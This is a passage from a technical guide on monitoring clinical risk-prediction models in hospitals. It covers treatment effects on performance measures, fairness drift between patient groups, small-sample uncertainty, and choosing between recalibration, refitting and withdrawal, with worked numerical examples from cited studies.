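Adding treatment to a model's inputs does not produce those two risks. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, show why with PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke. It gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication a five-year risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. Stopping the tablets would not make her safer, because the difference arises from people who take them being more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study based on PREDICT data, describes changing inputs in this way as widespread.

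Leaving treatment out of a model causes a different error. A model built to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. If doctors had sent them home because of that prediction, more of them would probably have died.

A better model estimates the risk under each treatment option. Its developers have to adjust for the reasons some patients got the treatment and others did not, and they can never be sure that the records contain all of those reasons. They also need data on similar patients with and without treatment. These data become harder to find as staff come to trust the model, because eventually almost every high-risk patient gets treated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation to examine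 how too much trust in a model can delay the detection of a decline in its performance. With data from randomised trials, developers don't have to adjust for why patients were treated, but trials are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital treats.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that works with an ordinary model. It uses E, the change in the overall event rate that the model has caused:

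true PPV = observed PPV − E ÷ (share of patients flagged)

true sensitivity = 1 − (missed cases as a share of all patients) ÷ (observed event rate − E)

In the septic shock example, the event rate fell from 10% to 6%, so E is −4 percentage points. The model flags 17% of patients and misses cases that make up 2% of all patients. The corrected PPV is 23.5% + 4/17, or 47%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 2/(6 + 4), or 80%. Both match the values without treatment.

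A hospital cannot observe E, because it does not know what the event rate would have been this year without the model. It has to estimate E by multiplying the treatment's average effect by the increase in the share of patients treated. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by 25 percentage points on average, and the alerts raise the share of patients treated from 5% to 21%. Then E is −0.25 × 0.16, or −4 percentage points. If the hospital overestimated the effect at 30 points, the corrected PPV would be 52% instead of 47%.

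In simulations with a million patients, the correction produced estimates close to the true values, but no one has yet shown that it works in a live hospital. It also assumes that each patient or hospital stay gets one prediction and that the model affects care only through alerts. Some sepsis scores meet neither condition, because they update every 15 minutes on a screen anyone can read.

### Using earlier data and records of what staff did

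The easiest way to estimate the event rate without alerts is to use the rate from before launch, but that rate can go out of date. Suppose a rise in infections increases the rate of septic shock without alerts from 10% to 12%. Among 10,000 patients, that means 1,200 cases instead of 1,000. If the model still flags 80% of cases, it now misses 240 instead of 200. A correction that assumes 1,000 cases would put the model's sensitivity at 76%, even though it is still 80%. Hospitals without the alerts can supply a current rate, but their patients and treatments may differ, and there will be fewer such hospitals if the model is widely adopted.

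Watching whether outcomes improve after launch has the same weakness. Ansari and colleagues note that an improvement may come from the season or other changes in care. An accurate model may also fail to improve outcomes because clinicians don't trust it enough to act on its predictions.

Records of what staff did after each alert help to decide between these explanations. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that if staff usually follow a model's recommendations and its accuracy appears to fall, the model may be succeeding. In the septic shock example, a treatment that halves the risk should produce an O:E of 0.5 if staff treated all 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 30%. If they treated only 100, the treatment could have prevented about 15 of the 300 expected cases, for an O:E of 0.95. With so few treated, an O:E of 0.5 would need another explanation, such as a faulty data feed or a change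 in the patients.

The log should record the treatment and when it began, because a click that dismisses an alert does not show whether the patient received antibiotics. It should also cover patients whom staff treated without an alert. A team retraining the model can then at least identify the outcomes that treatment may have changed. Deleting those patients from the training data would not solve the problem, because it would remove mostly high-risk people.

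## Checking that a model stays fair between groups

A model can fail one group of patients while its overall figures barely change. Suppose 5% of sepsis cases occur in patients who speak little English, and the model's sensitivity for these patients falls from 80% to 40%. Overall sensitivity then falls only from 80% to 78%. To detect this kind of change, called fairness drift, staff have to repeatedly measure the *fairness gap*, the difference between two groups in a chosen measure.

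Many models have gone into use without an initial check for fairness between groups. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* examined four common readmission models and found that they had undergone little or no evaluation for bias, although all had been available for more than a decade. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a similar lack of subgroup testing for most scores that hospitals use to detect deteriorating patients.

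### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 30% or 2%, and these risks are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 people, A and B. The decision threshold is 10%, so the model flags everyone with a 30% risk. High-risk patients are more common in group A.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (30% risk) | 300 | 100 |
| Not flagged (2% risk) | 700 | 900 |
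| Patients who have the outcome | 104 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| False alarms among patients without the outcome | 23% | 7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 30% | 30% |
| Net benefit (in true alerts) | 67 | 22 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and an alert means the same for a patient in either. But it misses a much larger share of cases in group B and raises false alarms for a much larger share of healthy people in group A. Patients in either group could argue that the model treats them unfairly.

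A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. In any group,

PPV ÷ (1 − PPV) = (sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate) × (outcome rate ÷ (1 − outcome rate))

If the last term differs between two groups, their PPVs can match only if their sensitivities or false alarm rates differ. The one exception is a model that raises no false alarms.

The hospital could make the sensitivities equal by also flagging about 577 of the low-risk patients in group B. That would find 11.5 more cases but add 565 false alarms. At this threshold, nine false alarms offset the benefit of one true alert, so group B's net benefit would fall from 22 to −29. By the hospital's own standard, group B would be better off with no alerts. Separate thresholds for racial groups can also raise problems under anti-discrimination law, which a later section covers.

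The conflict has arisen with UTICalc, a tool that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection. A revision meant to make the tool fairer between racial groups made its sensitivity more similar across them. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, argue that comparing sensitivities is incomplete because it ignores what happens to patients after the prediction. They therefore assess the tool with a decision tree that includes the value of each patient outcome.

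Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used simulated data to test recalibrating a model separately for each group. This improved the model's calibration, but the gap in error rates between groups widened in 28 of 48 runs and narrowed in only 19.

### Which gap to track

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a fairness measure a policy decision, because the trade-offs differ between critical-care triage and screening. Roy and colleagues base the choice on the harm each error does. For readmission, they would compare missed cases between groups, since a missed patient goes home without support, while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. They would do the same for sepsis, but with the alarm rate held fixed. For death in intensive care, they would compare calibration, because doctors use the predicted risk itself when they talk to families about treatment.

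*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) reviewed 42 papers and found 63 fairness measures. Only 19 were proposed for health care, and only one measured clinical usefulness. The table gives the review's ratings of the main types.

| Measure compared between groups | Rating | Reason |
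|---|---|---|
| AUC | Recommended alongside a calibration measure | It shows only ranking |
| Calibration error | Use with caution | It needs a calibration plot for each group |
| Sensitivity and false alarm rate | Use with caution, and report both | They depend on the threshold |
| Equalised odds (both of these in one measure) | Inadvisable | It mixes two kinds of error |
| Accuracy | Inadvisable | It counts every error equally |
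| Net benefit | Recommended if it has a clear clinical rationale | It needs more testing |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they did not test the measures on data. The case for net benefit is still strong because it reflects the decision that the model supports. Its weakness is that a group with fewer cases has less to gain. In the example, the highest net benefit that even a perfect model could give is 48 for group B and 104 for group A. Staff should therefore compare each group's result with what that group would get without the model.

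Calculating the AUC separately for each group also doesn't show whether scores are comparable between groups. Suppose a model ranks women perfectly among women and men perfectly among men, but estimates every woman's risk at half its true value. Both AUCs are 1, yet a woman who will have a heart attack may score below a man who won't. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a version of the AUC that ranks each group's members against the whole population.

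All these measures except the alert rate depend on the recorded outcome being correct. Matos and colleagues cite a US model that used health care costs to represent health needs. Black patients had had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and the model underestimated their needs. Comparing predicted with actual costs could have shown no problem. When the outcome is doubtful, the review suggests comparing how often the model flags each group, preferably among patients with similar illnesses.

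Leaving race or sex out of a model's inputs does not make it fair. The review describes a glaucoma study in which the rate of predicted surgery differed between the sexes by 13.4 percentage points without such inputs and by 3.8 with them. The review also describes a diabetes model by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, in which adding ethnicity to the inputs increased the net benefit for Asian and Black people. Their *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2025) sets out the net benefit approach.

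The same gap between groups can also matter more in one model than in another. A model with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups may be good enough for clinical use in both, while a model with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60 is not good enough for the worse-served group. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences.

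### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

The most detailed study of fairness drift is *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients at VA hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The team used data from 2013 to build three random forest models, which predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs, which did not include race, followed those of a risk calculator that US surgeons already use.

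The team then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. It also tested a second version of each model, which it recalibrated whenever the Adwin method described earlier detected worsening calibration in the whole population. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

At the start, the team found no clear gaps in AUC or calibration. The models' sensitivity was lower for women than for men, by 14 percentage points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia, and their specificity was higher. All three outcomes were less common in women, so a single threshold would produce gaps like these even in a well-calibrated model, as it did for group B.

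| Gap | Without updates | With updates for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Race: accuracy and specificity for pneumonia | Grew, because both groups got worse but Black patients more so | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Sex: accuracy and specificity for all three outcomes | Grew | Returned almost to its starting size for readmission, grew less for death, and showed no clear change for pneumonia |
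| Sex: calibration for pneumonia | Narrowed, because calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women | Calibration improved more for men, so the gap was wider than without updates |

The last row shows that the gap between men and women can narrow because the model's predictions for men get worse, which does nothing for women. The updates widened the gap mainly by improving predictions for men. A hospital that watched only the gap would have preferred the model without updates, so it also needs to see each group's results.

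For readmission, performance declined for both Black and White patients, but the gaps between them stayed stable. Calibration gaps by race were also generally stable for all three outcomes, although they increased in 2023 for pneumonia and readmission.

Updates for the whole population mostly fit the largest group, which here was men, who had 91% of the operations. The same procedure reduced one gap between groups, left another unchanged and widened a third, so its effect on fairness was hard to predict.

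Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They could not study patients who were neither Black nor White, because there were too few in each quarter. The VA's records also describe race and sex too coarsely to examine narrower groups. The study measured the models' performance but not whether drift led to worse decisions or health.

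The study also reports accuracy, which Matos and colleagues advise against. About 98% of patients did not get pneumonia, so accuracy for that outcome is almost the same as specificity. The team chose thresholds that maximised the average of sensitivity and specificity, rather than thresholds at which a surgeon would act differently. The growing gaps between groups are therefore mainly differences in false alarm rates, at thresholds that a hospital might not use.

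In an earlier paper, Davis and colleagues asked whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because its fairness has changed. The surgery study does not settle this, but one possible answer is to use a minimum performance level. If the model falls below that level for one group, the hospital should stop relying on it for that group, even if the gap between groups has not grown.

### Too few events in small groups

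When a group has 20 events in a quarter, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 17.5 percentage points either way, as at the small hospital described earlier. For a group with 400 events, the margin is about 4 points. The difference in sensitivity between the two groups has a margin of about 18 points, almost all of it due to the smaller group.

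A hospital needs about 1,100 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in sensitivity between 80% in one group and 75% in the other. A group with 20 events a quarter would take more than 13 years to reach that number.

Even the national veterans' study had this problem. About 3,700 women had surgery each quarter and fewer than 40 of them died, so a sensitivity of 80% for deaths among women would be uncertain by more than 12 percentage points. Specificity, which depends on the thousands of women who survived, would be uncertain by only about one point. This may partly explain why the study found clear drift in specificity but not in sensitivity.

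Three remedies can reduce the uncertainty. The table starts from the group with 20 events.

| Remedy | Uncertainty in sensitivity | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Use five years of data instead of one quarter | About 4 points | A recent decline |
| Pool the quarter's data from 20 similar hospitals | About 4 points | A fault at one hospital |
| Use a statistical model that borrows strength from other groups | About 9 points in the example below | A group that is unlike the others |

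The simplest way to get enough cases is to average over a longer period, but if sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% a year ago, a five-year average would still be 76%. Pooling data across hospitals is faster, provided they use the same model version, threshold and outcome definition.

The third remedy combines a group's own result with the average for all groups. The weight on the group's result is b² ÷ (b² + s²), where b is the typical difference between a group's true sensitivity and the average, and s is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose the model detects 12 of the group's 20 cases, or 60%, while the average is 80%. If b is 5 points and s is about 9, the weight is 0.24 and the combined estimate is 75%. If b is 10 points instead, the estimate is 69%.

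This method prevents staff from overreacting to a few unlucky cases. But it can make a failing model look adequate in the group that differs most from the rest. The result also depends on b, which is hard to estimate from a handful of groups. It makes sense to publish the group's own figure and its interval alongside the combined estimate, and to have clinicians review the missed cases individually. Eight missed cases are too few for a precise rate but enough to reveal a shared cause, such as a missing test.

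### Missing and unreliable group data

A hospital can only compare the groups it records. *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness* matched homeless services' records with the health records of patients who had visited an emergency department or stayed in hospital. The health records potentially missed homelessness in 64% of emergency visits and 39% of admissions. The patients whose homelessness was missed were younger and more often had family with them, so results for the recorded group may not apply to everyone who is homeless.

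Wrong labels can also shrink a measured gap. *Characteristics of Adults With Addictions and Mental Health Problems*, a study from Alberta, used a definition of homelessness that finds only 19% to 36% of homeless people but has a specificity of 99.9%. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients are homeless and the definition finds 30% of them. It correctly labels 300 people as homeless but wrongly labels 99 of the 99,000 who have homes, so about a quarter of the group labelled homeless is housed. If the model's sensitivity is 60% for homeless patients and 80% for others, and both groups have the outcome equally often, the measured sensitivity for the group labelled homeless will be about 65%. A change in how carefully staff record housing could therefore change the measured gap and be mistaken for fairness drift.

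Fairness checks should include patients with missing data as a separate "not recorded" group, and staff should track its size. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd et al. (2023) tested a widely used Epic score at eight US hospitals. Epic did not report how well the score worked by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Bias measures were 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity, so an audit that left out the second group would have missed the worst result.

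### Overlapping groups and tests of audit methods

A model can perform poorly for Black women even when separate checks by race and by sex find no problem. But combining characteristics creates many small groups, which can show large gaps by chance. If an audit compares 14 groups with three cases each, and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in all of them, there is about a 78% chance that measured sensitivity will differ by at least 67 percentage points between the best and worst groups.

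Roy and colleagues simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, so they knew which disparities were real. They audited the models by 15 characteristics, such as income and age, and by some combinations of these. Groups defined by both race and insurance had the largest gap, averaging 70 points, but the smallest of these groups had about three cases. The team reported such gaps without claiming they were real.

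Their audit also shows how "no significant gap" can mislead. The gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. However, the smallest age group had so few cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. A report should therefore give the smallest gap the audit could have reliably detected next to each gap it found.

The team's tool was meant to tell whether a gap between groups arose because the model relied on misleading inputs or because it was tested against wrong outcome labels. The tool was right in all 144 cases when the team told it which inputs were misleading. When that list was wrong, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the inputs were to blame, and it gave no warning.

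Roy and colleagues also tested a cumulative sum chart of the gap between patients with commercial insurance and those who had Medicaid or no insurance. Its 27 false alarms and seven of its eight missed changes came from different random draws of simulated patients, though the same program generated them all. An alarm limit that suits one hospital may therefore fail at another. The chart's normal range was based on only eight periods of 1,200 patients, and a longer baseline might help. All these results come from simulated data, so they show how an audit can fail but not how often real audits do.

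Other methods search the data for groups that nobody thought to define. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, focus on groups where predicted risks do not match outcomes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and tightens the significance level to allow for the number of comparisons. With 50 groups, the level falls from 5% to 0.1%, and a gap must be about 1.7 times as large to be significant. A hospital can keep some of its ability to detect smaller gaps by naming a few groups in advance and treating anything else the search finds as provisional until checked on new patients.

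### An audit of a model in daily use

*Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2025) examines both a live model's predictions and the care that followed. The model, CHARTwatch, predicts death or transfer to intensive care on the general medical wards of a large academic hospital. When it flags a patient as high-risk, staff reassess the patient using a set procedure. The researchers compared the period from late 2020 to mid-2022, when the model was in use, with an earlier period for which they calculated the scores afterwards.

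Sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms. This difference alone does not prove that the model is unfair, because a higher underlying risk among these patients could also produce it. Whether it harms them depends on what a false alarm leads to. An extra set of vital signs is a small burden, but an unnecessary conversation about dying may distress them.

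The clearest change in care was among homeless patients. The share with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The procedure may have corrected an earlier neglect of these patients' wishes, but the number of orders does not show what the patients chose or how well staff explained the choice.

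The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the change was not significant in any single group. The study was not randomised, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall. The hospital had no reliable data on race, gender identity or language, and no data on how clinicians responded to each alert. Too few patients died or went to intensive care for the team to examine overlapping groups.

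Differences in how often staff act on alerts matter because a model can detect cases equally well in two groups and still lead to unequal help. Suppose a model flags 80% of cases in each group, and staff act on 90% of those alerts in one group but only 60% in the other. Staff then help 72% of cases in the first group and 48% in the second.

Unequal responses to alerts can also distort fairness measures. In the septic shock example from the previous section, the model's PPV was 47% when nobody acted on its alerts, and treatment halved the risk. If staff treat 90% of flagged patients in one group and 60% in the other, the measured PPVs will be 26% and 33%. The model will seem to work worse for the group that gets more treatment, and adjusting it to close the gap would be a mistake because the gap comes from unequal treatment. An audit should therefore split that section's treatment log by group.

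## Choosing a repair and releasing the new version

An alarm does not always mean that the model needs changing. At the Mayo Clinic the cause was a new laboratory code, and in the septic shock example it was successful treatment. Retraining would have been the wrong repair in both cases. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI on tissue samples, treats retraining as an option once staff have found the cause of a shift, not as an automatic response.

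### Finding the cause and rating the drift

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no outcome data. Staff can look for missing, late or recoded inputs, then new versions of equipment and software, then a new definition of the outcome. They can also consult the treatment log. If none of these explains the decline, the likely cause is a real change in the patients or their care. Staff also need to label records from any period with a faulty data feed, so that nobody later trains a model on them.

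Rotalinti and colleagues, writing for the MHRA group, propose rating a drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, and placing it in one of four risk categories. Size can be measured as a loss of AUC, a calibration error, or the number of patients whose care would differ because of the altered predictions. The number of patients is the easiest to weigh against harm. Impact includes legal duties, fairness and workload as well as safety, so a drift that endangers nobody may still matter if it disadvantages a protected group.

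The group describes responses only for the two extremes of drift. A sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify suspending the system at once, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. For a slow, small drift in a screening tool, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The group gives no numerical limits, because these depend on the clinical setting.

The right repair depends on the cause of the problem, while the rating determines only how quickly to act. A failed data feed is urgent and may take an hour to fix. A ten-year fall in surgical deaths is not urgent, but it makes every predicted risk wrong. The group expects a sudden, large drift to lead to a model update "regardless of root cause". Following that advice literally is risky because the wrong update can make predictions worse. Suspending the model gives staff time to find the cause.

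### The possible repairs

| Repair | When it fits | Outcome data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | An input is missing, late or in the wrong form | None |
| Change the threshold | The model still ranks patients well but raises too many or too few alerts | Enough cases to measure sensitivity and PPV at the new threshold |
| Correct the intercept | Everyone's odds are too high or too low by a similar factor | Tens of events |
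| Correct the intercept and slope | Predictions are also too extreme, or not extreme enough | Tens of events for a rough correction, hundreds for a precise one |
| Refit the model | Individual inputs have become more or less important | Often hundreds of events, and more for complex models |
| Add an input | A new treatment, test or risk factor affects the outcome | As for refitting, including events among people with the new factor |
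| Replace the model | The inputs, outcome or design no longer suit the decision | As for a new model |
| Withdraw the model | No available repair makes it safe or useful | None |

### Correcting the intercept

Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 10% but only 6% of patients have the outcome. In log odds, 10% is ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20, and 6% is ln(0.06/0.94), or −2.75. The difference is about −0.55, and adding it to every patient's log odds lowers all the predictions. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log odds of −1.39. The adjustment lowers this to −1.94, which is a risk of about 12.6%.

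This shortcut is approximate because a fixed shift in log odds changes different risks by different amounts. Suppose 800 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and 200 have a predicted risk of 30%, so the average is 10%. After the shift, their risks are 2.9% and 19.8%, and the new average is 6.3%, not 6%. The more the predicted risks vary between patients, the larger the shortcut's error can be.

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact method, which is to estimate the calibration intercept, a, and add it to every patient's log odds. The average prediction then equals the observed rate. In the example, a is −0.61, so the 20% prediction becomes 12.0%.

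The observed outcome rate has to be compared with the model's average prediction for the same patients, not with the outcome rate in the original data. Vergouwe and colleagues applied a model of slow-growing prostate cancer, built on hospital patients, to men from a screening programme. In the original data 20% had this cancer, compared with 49% in the new group, a difference of about 1.4 in log odds. But the model's intercept needed a correction of 2.58, because the model had predicted very low probabilities for the screened men. In their second example, six-month deaths after a head injury rose from 24% to 34%, yet the intercept needed almost no correction because the new patients' characteristics already accounted for the higher death rate.

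In the worked example, 60 of the 1,000 patients had events, which gives a 95% margin of error for a of about 0.27, so the correction of −0.61 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten events at the same event rate, the margin would be about 0.7, and the right correction could be zero.

### Changing the threshold instead

If a model's only output is an alert, changing the threshold can have the same effect as correcting the intercept. In the example, a corrected risk of 10% corresponds to an old score of about 17%. The same patients will trigger alerts whether the hospital corrects the scores and keeps the threshold at 10%, or leaves the scores alone and raises the threshold to about 17%. If clinicians or patients also see the risk itself, changing the threshold is not enough, because the old scores they see would still overstate the risk.

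Changing the threshold is useful when the hospital cannot alter the model. One breast-screening system's recall rate tripled after an equipment update, and Rotalinti and colleagues say that each software version needed its own threshold. A new threshold can restore the recall rate, but it cannot restore any ability to rank cases that the system lost in the update.

Outside health care, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared a loop that could retrain a model with a method that moved only the threshold. Moving the threshold cost less per decision under two of the three simulated drifts, and the loop reacted late when a drift damaged the model. The comparison was exploratory and costs in a hospital would differ, but the results support adjusting the threshold temporarily while staff collect data for a larger repair.

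### Correcting the slope and refitting

Correcting the slope as well means multiplying the old log odds by the calibration slope before adding an intercept. In the head injury example the slope was 1.25, so the correction lowered low risks and raised high ones. Because this changes every input's weight by the same factor, it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, and a model that ranks them badly needs new weights or new inputs.

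Refitting estimates every weight again. In the prostate example, Vergouwe and colleagues had data on 278 men, 136 of them with the slow-growing cancer, and a model with seven inputs. Refitting reversed the direction of one biopsy grade's effect and changed the weight of another grade from −0.05 to −1.74. But the AUC stayed at 0.75, and the expected calibration slope on new patients was 0.86, a sign that the model had learned chance patterns. Correcting only the intercept gave the same AUC and a slope of 1.01.

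Refitting can improve ranking in larger samples, but often only slightly. It raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.85 in 822 patients with head injuries and from 0.76 to 0.77 in 2,019 children with fever.

The number of patients needed to refit a model depends on factors including the number of inputs, the strength of their link to the outcome, the complexity of the model and the performance it must reach (*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, 2026). *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared three fixed amounts of motion-capture data collected after a drift. One type of model had its lowest average error with the smallest amount, 128, and another with 2,048. A test for whether enough data had been collected did better than any of the fixed amounts for both types of model.

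Teams can use both old and new data to update a model. One method that Jenkins and colleagues describe estimates the weights from all available years and the baseline risk from recent patients only. Another, *Bayesian updating*, starts from the old weights and adjusts them using new data. A "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 controls how much influence the old weights have. A factor of 0.8 increases the variance of the old weights, a measure of their uncertainty, by 25%, so the new data count for more.

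Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, compared these approaches in simulations. Correcting the baseline risk worked well when death rates changed and data were limited. Bayesian updating performed well overall, even with few events. Refitting produced abrupt changes in the weights. On real COVID-19 records, in which deaths were rare, no method was best.

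Refitting also builds into the new model any effect that the old one has had on treatment. In the simulated intensive care study described earlier, no updating method always preserved performance, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

### Adding inputs, replacing and withdrawing

A new drug that halves the risk of death makes a model's errors differ between patients who take it and patients who don't. Correcting the intercept would give both groups a risk between those of treated and untreated patients. The drug has to be added as an input, but soon after the drug is introduced, few patients will have taken it long enough to have an outcome. In simulations by Tanner and colleagues where a new input was added and data were scarce, Bayesian updating ranked patients better than refitting did. The earlier warning about using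 treatment as an input still applies.

Replacing a model makes sense when it was built for a different decision or leaves out much of what determines the outcome. However, a new model may discard information captured by the old one and may confuse people who were used to the old one.

Some models should be withdrawn rather than repaired. Refitting the student depression detectors on one more year of data, for example, would probably produce another model that failed the year after. A hospital should also withdraw a model if it has no way to tell whether a repair worked.

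After a hospital withdraws a model, someone has to remove its score from screens and order sets, restore the checks it replaced and tell other users of the product. The hospital should keep the model and its stored scores, because questions about a patient's care may arise years later.

### Letting a statistical test choose the repair

Vergouwe and colleagues designed a test that accepts a larger repair only if the data clearly support it. The test compares how well each version fits recent patients:

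1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original after an intercept correction. If it does not fit significantly better, correct the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original after an intercept and slope correction. If it does not fit significantly better, correct both. If it does, use the refitted model.

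In the prostate example, the refitted model was significantly better than the original (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than the original with a corrected intercept (p = 0.40), so the test stopped at the second step.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a test that also works for machine learning models. In their simulations, the test usually selected no change or a modest recalibration when the mix of patients changed, an intercept correction when the outcome rate changed, and refitting when the links between inputs and outcome changed. These repairs calibrated the models as well as or better than more complex repairs did. On VA hospital data, however, the test selected simpler repairs than later results justified because the samples were small.

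The bias towards small changes is usually sensible. If a correction is too small, the remaining error will show up at the next check, but refitting the model on too few patients can add errors to every weight.

### Five strategies after lung transplants

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared five strategies for updating a US model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Predictions of one-year survival help decide who receives donor lungs. The researchers built the model on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. Each update used only patients from the period since the previous update. Three months of data included about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

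The table gives the calibration slope, which should be 1, for each strategy and interval.

| Strategy | Every quarter | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Correct the intercept | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Correct the intercept and slope | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Use Vergouwe and colleagues' test | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
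| Refit | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Contrary to the paper's abstract, its results show that more frequent updating was not better for every strategy, with refitting as the exception. A quarterly refit estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, and its predictions had almost no relation to what happened. Its AUC was 0.570, compared with 0.603 for the model that was never updated. When each quarterly refit used the latest two years of patients, with about 480 deaths, the calibration slope rose to 0.76 and the AUC to 0.602.

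The test meant to prevent overfitting did not always do so. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that the test selected refitting in 5 of 24 quarterly checks. With checks every six months, it never selected refitting and had its best slope. Each update started from the previous one, so a bad refit stayed in place until the test selected another change. A hospital could avoid this by requiring a minimum number of events before the test can select a refit.

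Correcting the intercept, with or without the slope, gave the most consistent improvement and lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113 when done every quarter. But giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored about 0.115. By this measure, the model without updates was worse than predicting the average for everyone, and the best update was only slightly better. Improving a model with an AUC of 0.6 mainly requires more informative inputs, which no updating schedule can supply.

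The study probably also overstates the gains from frequent updates. It used the one-year outcomes of each quarter's patients to prepare the model for the next quarter. A real transplant programme would have to wait a year for those outcomes, so its model would always lag further behind.

### Retraining on only the latest data

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining only on recent patients is the best way to keep up with change. They used glucose records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted whether someone would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. The team divided each of four datasets into six chronological batches and retrained the model after each batch.

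The last four columns give the average gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

| Data used for retraining | AUC | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

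Bilionis and colleagues found that, on average, retraining on the latest batch gave wider gaps between groups by age, education and income than retraining on all past data, but a narrower gap by sex. Compared with not retraining, it widened only the age gap, by one point. These results only partly support their conclusion that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups.

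The evidence is clearer that training on all past data made predictions more stable than training on the latest batch. The team retrained each model on resampled data and measured how much its predictions for the same person varied. The score for this variation was 0.11 with the latest batch and 0.07 to 0.08 with all past data.

The random sample was the same size as an average batch, so the amount of data does not explain why it led to better ranking of patients. A more likely reason is that its data were more varied, because it drew on everyone seen so far, while each batch held many weeks of records from only about 20 people on average. With so few people, the gaps between groups are also uncertain. Using recent data is less risky for a hospital with thousands of new patients a month, but it should still check how many different people the records come from, and how many are in each group.

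### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

Updating a model on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and staff, and it guarantees that somebody looks at the model. Jenkins and colleagues report that QRISK, a UK model of heart disease and stroke, is updated every year. But scheduled updates can change a model that is working well, and they leave a sudden fault uncorrected until the next date. Updates triggered by monitoring avoid unnecessary changes, but they depend on the monitoring being able to detect the problem.

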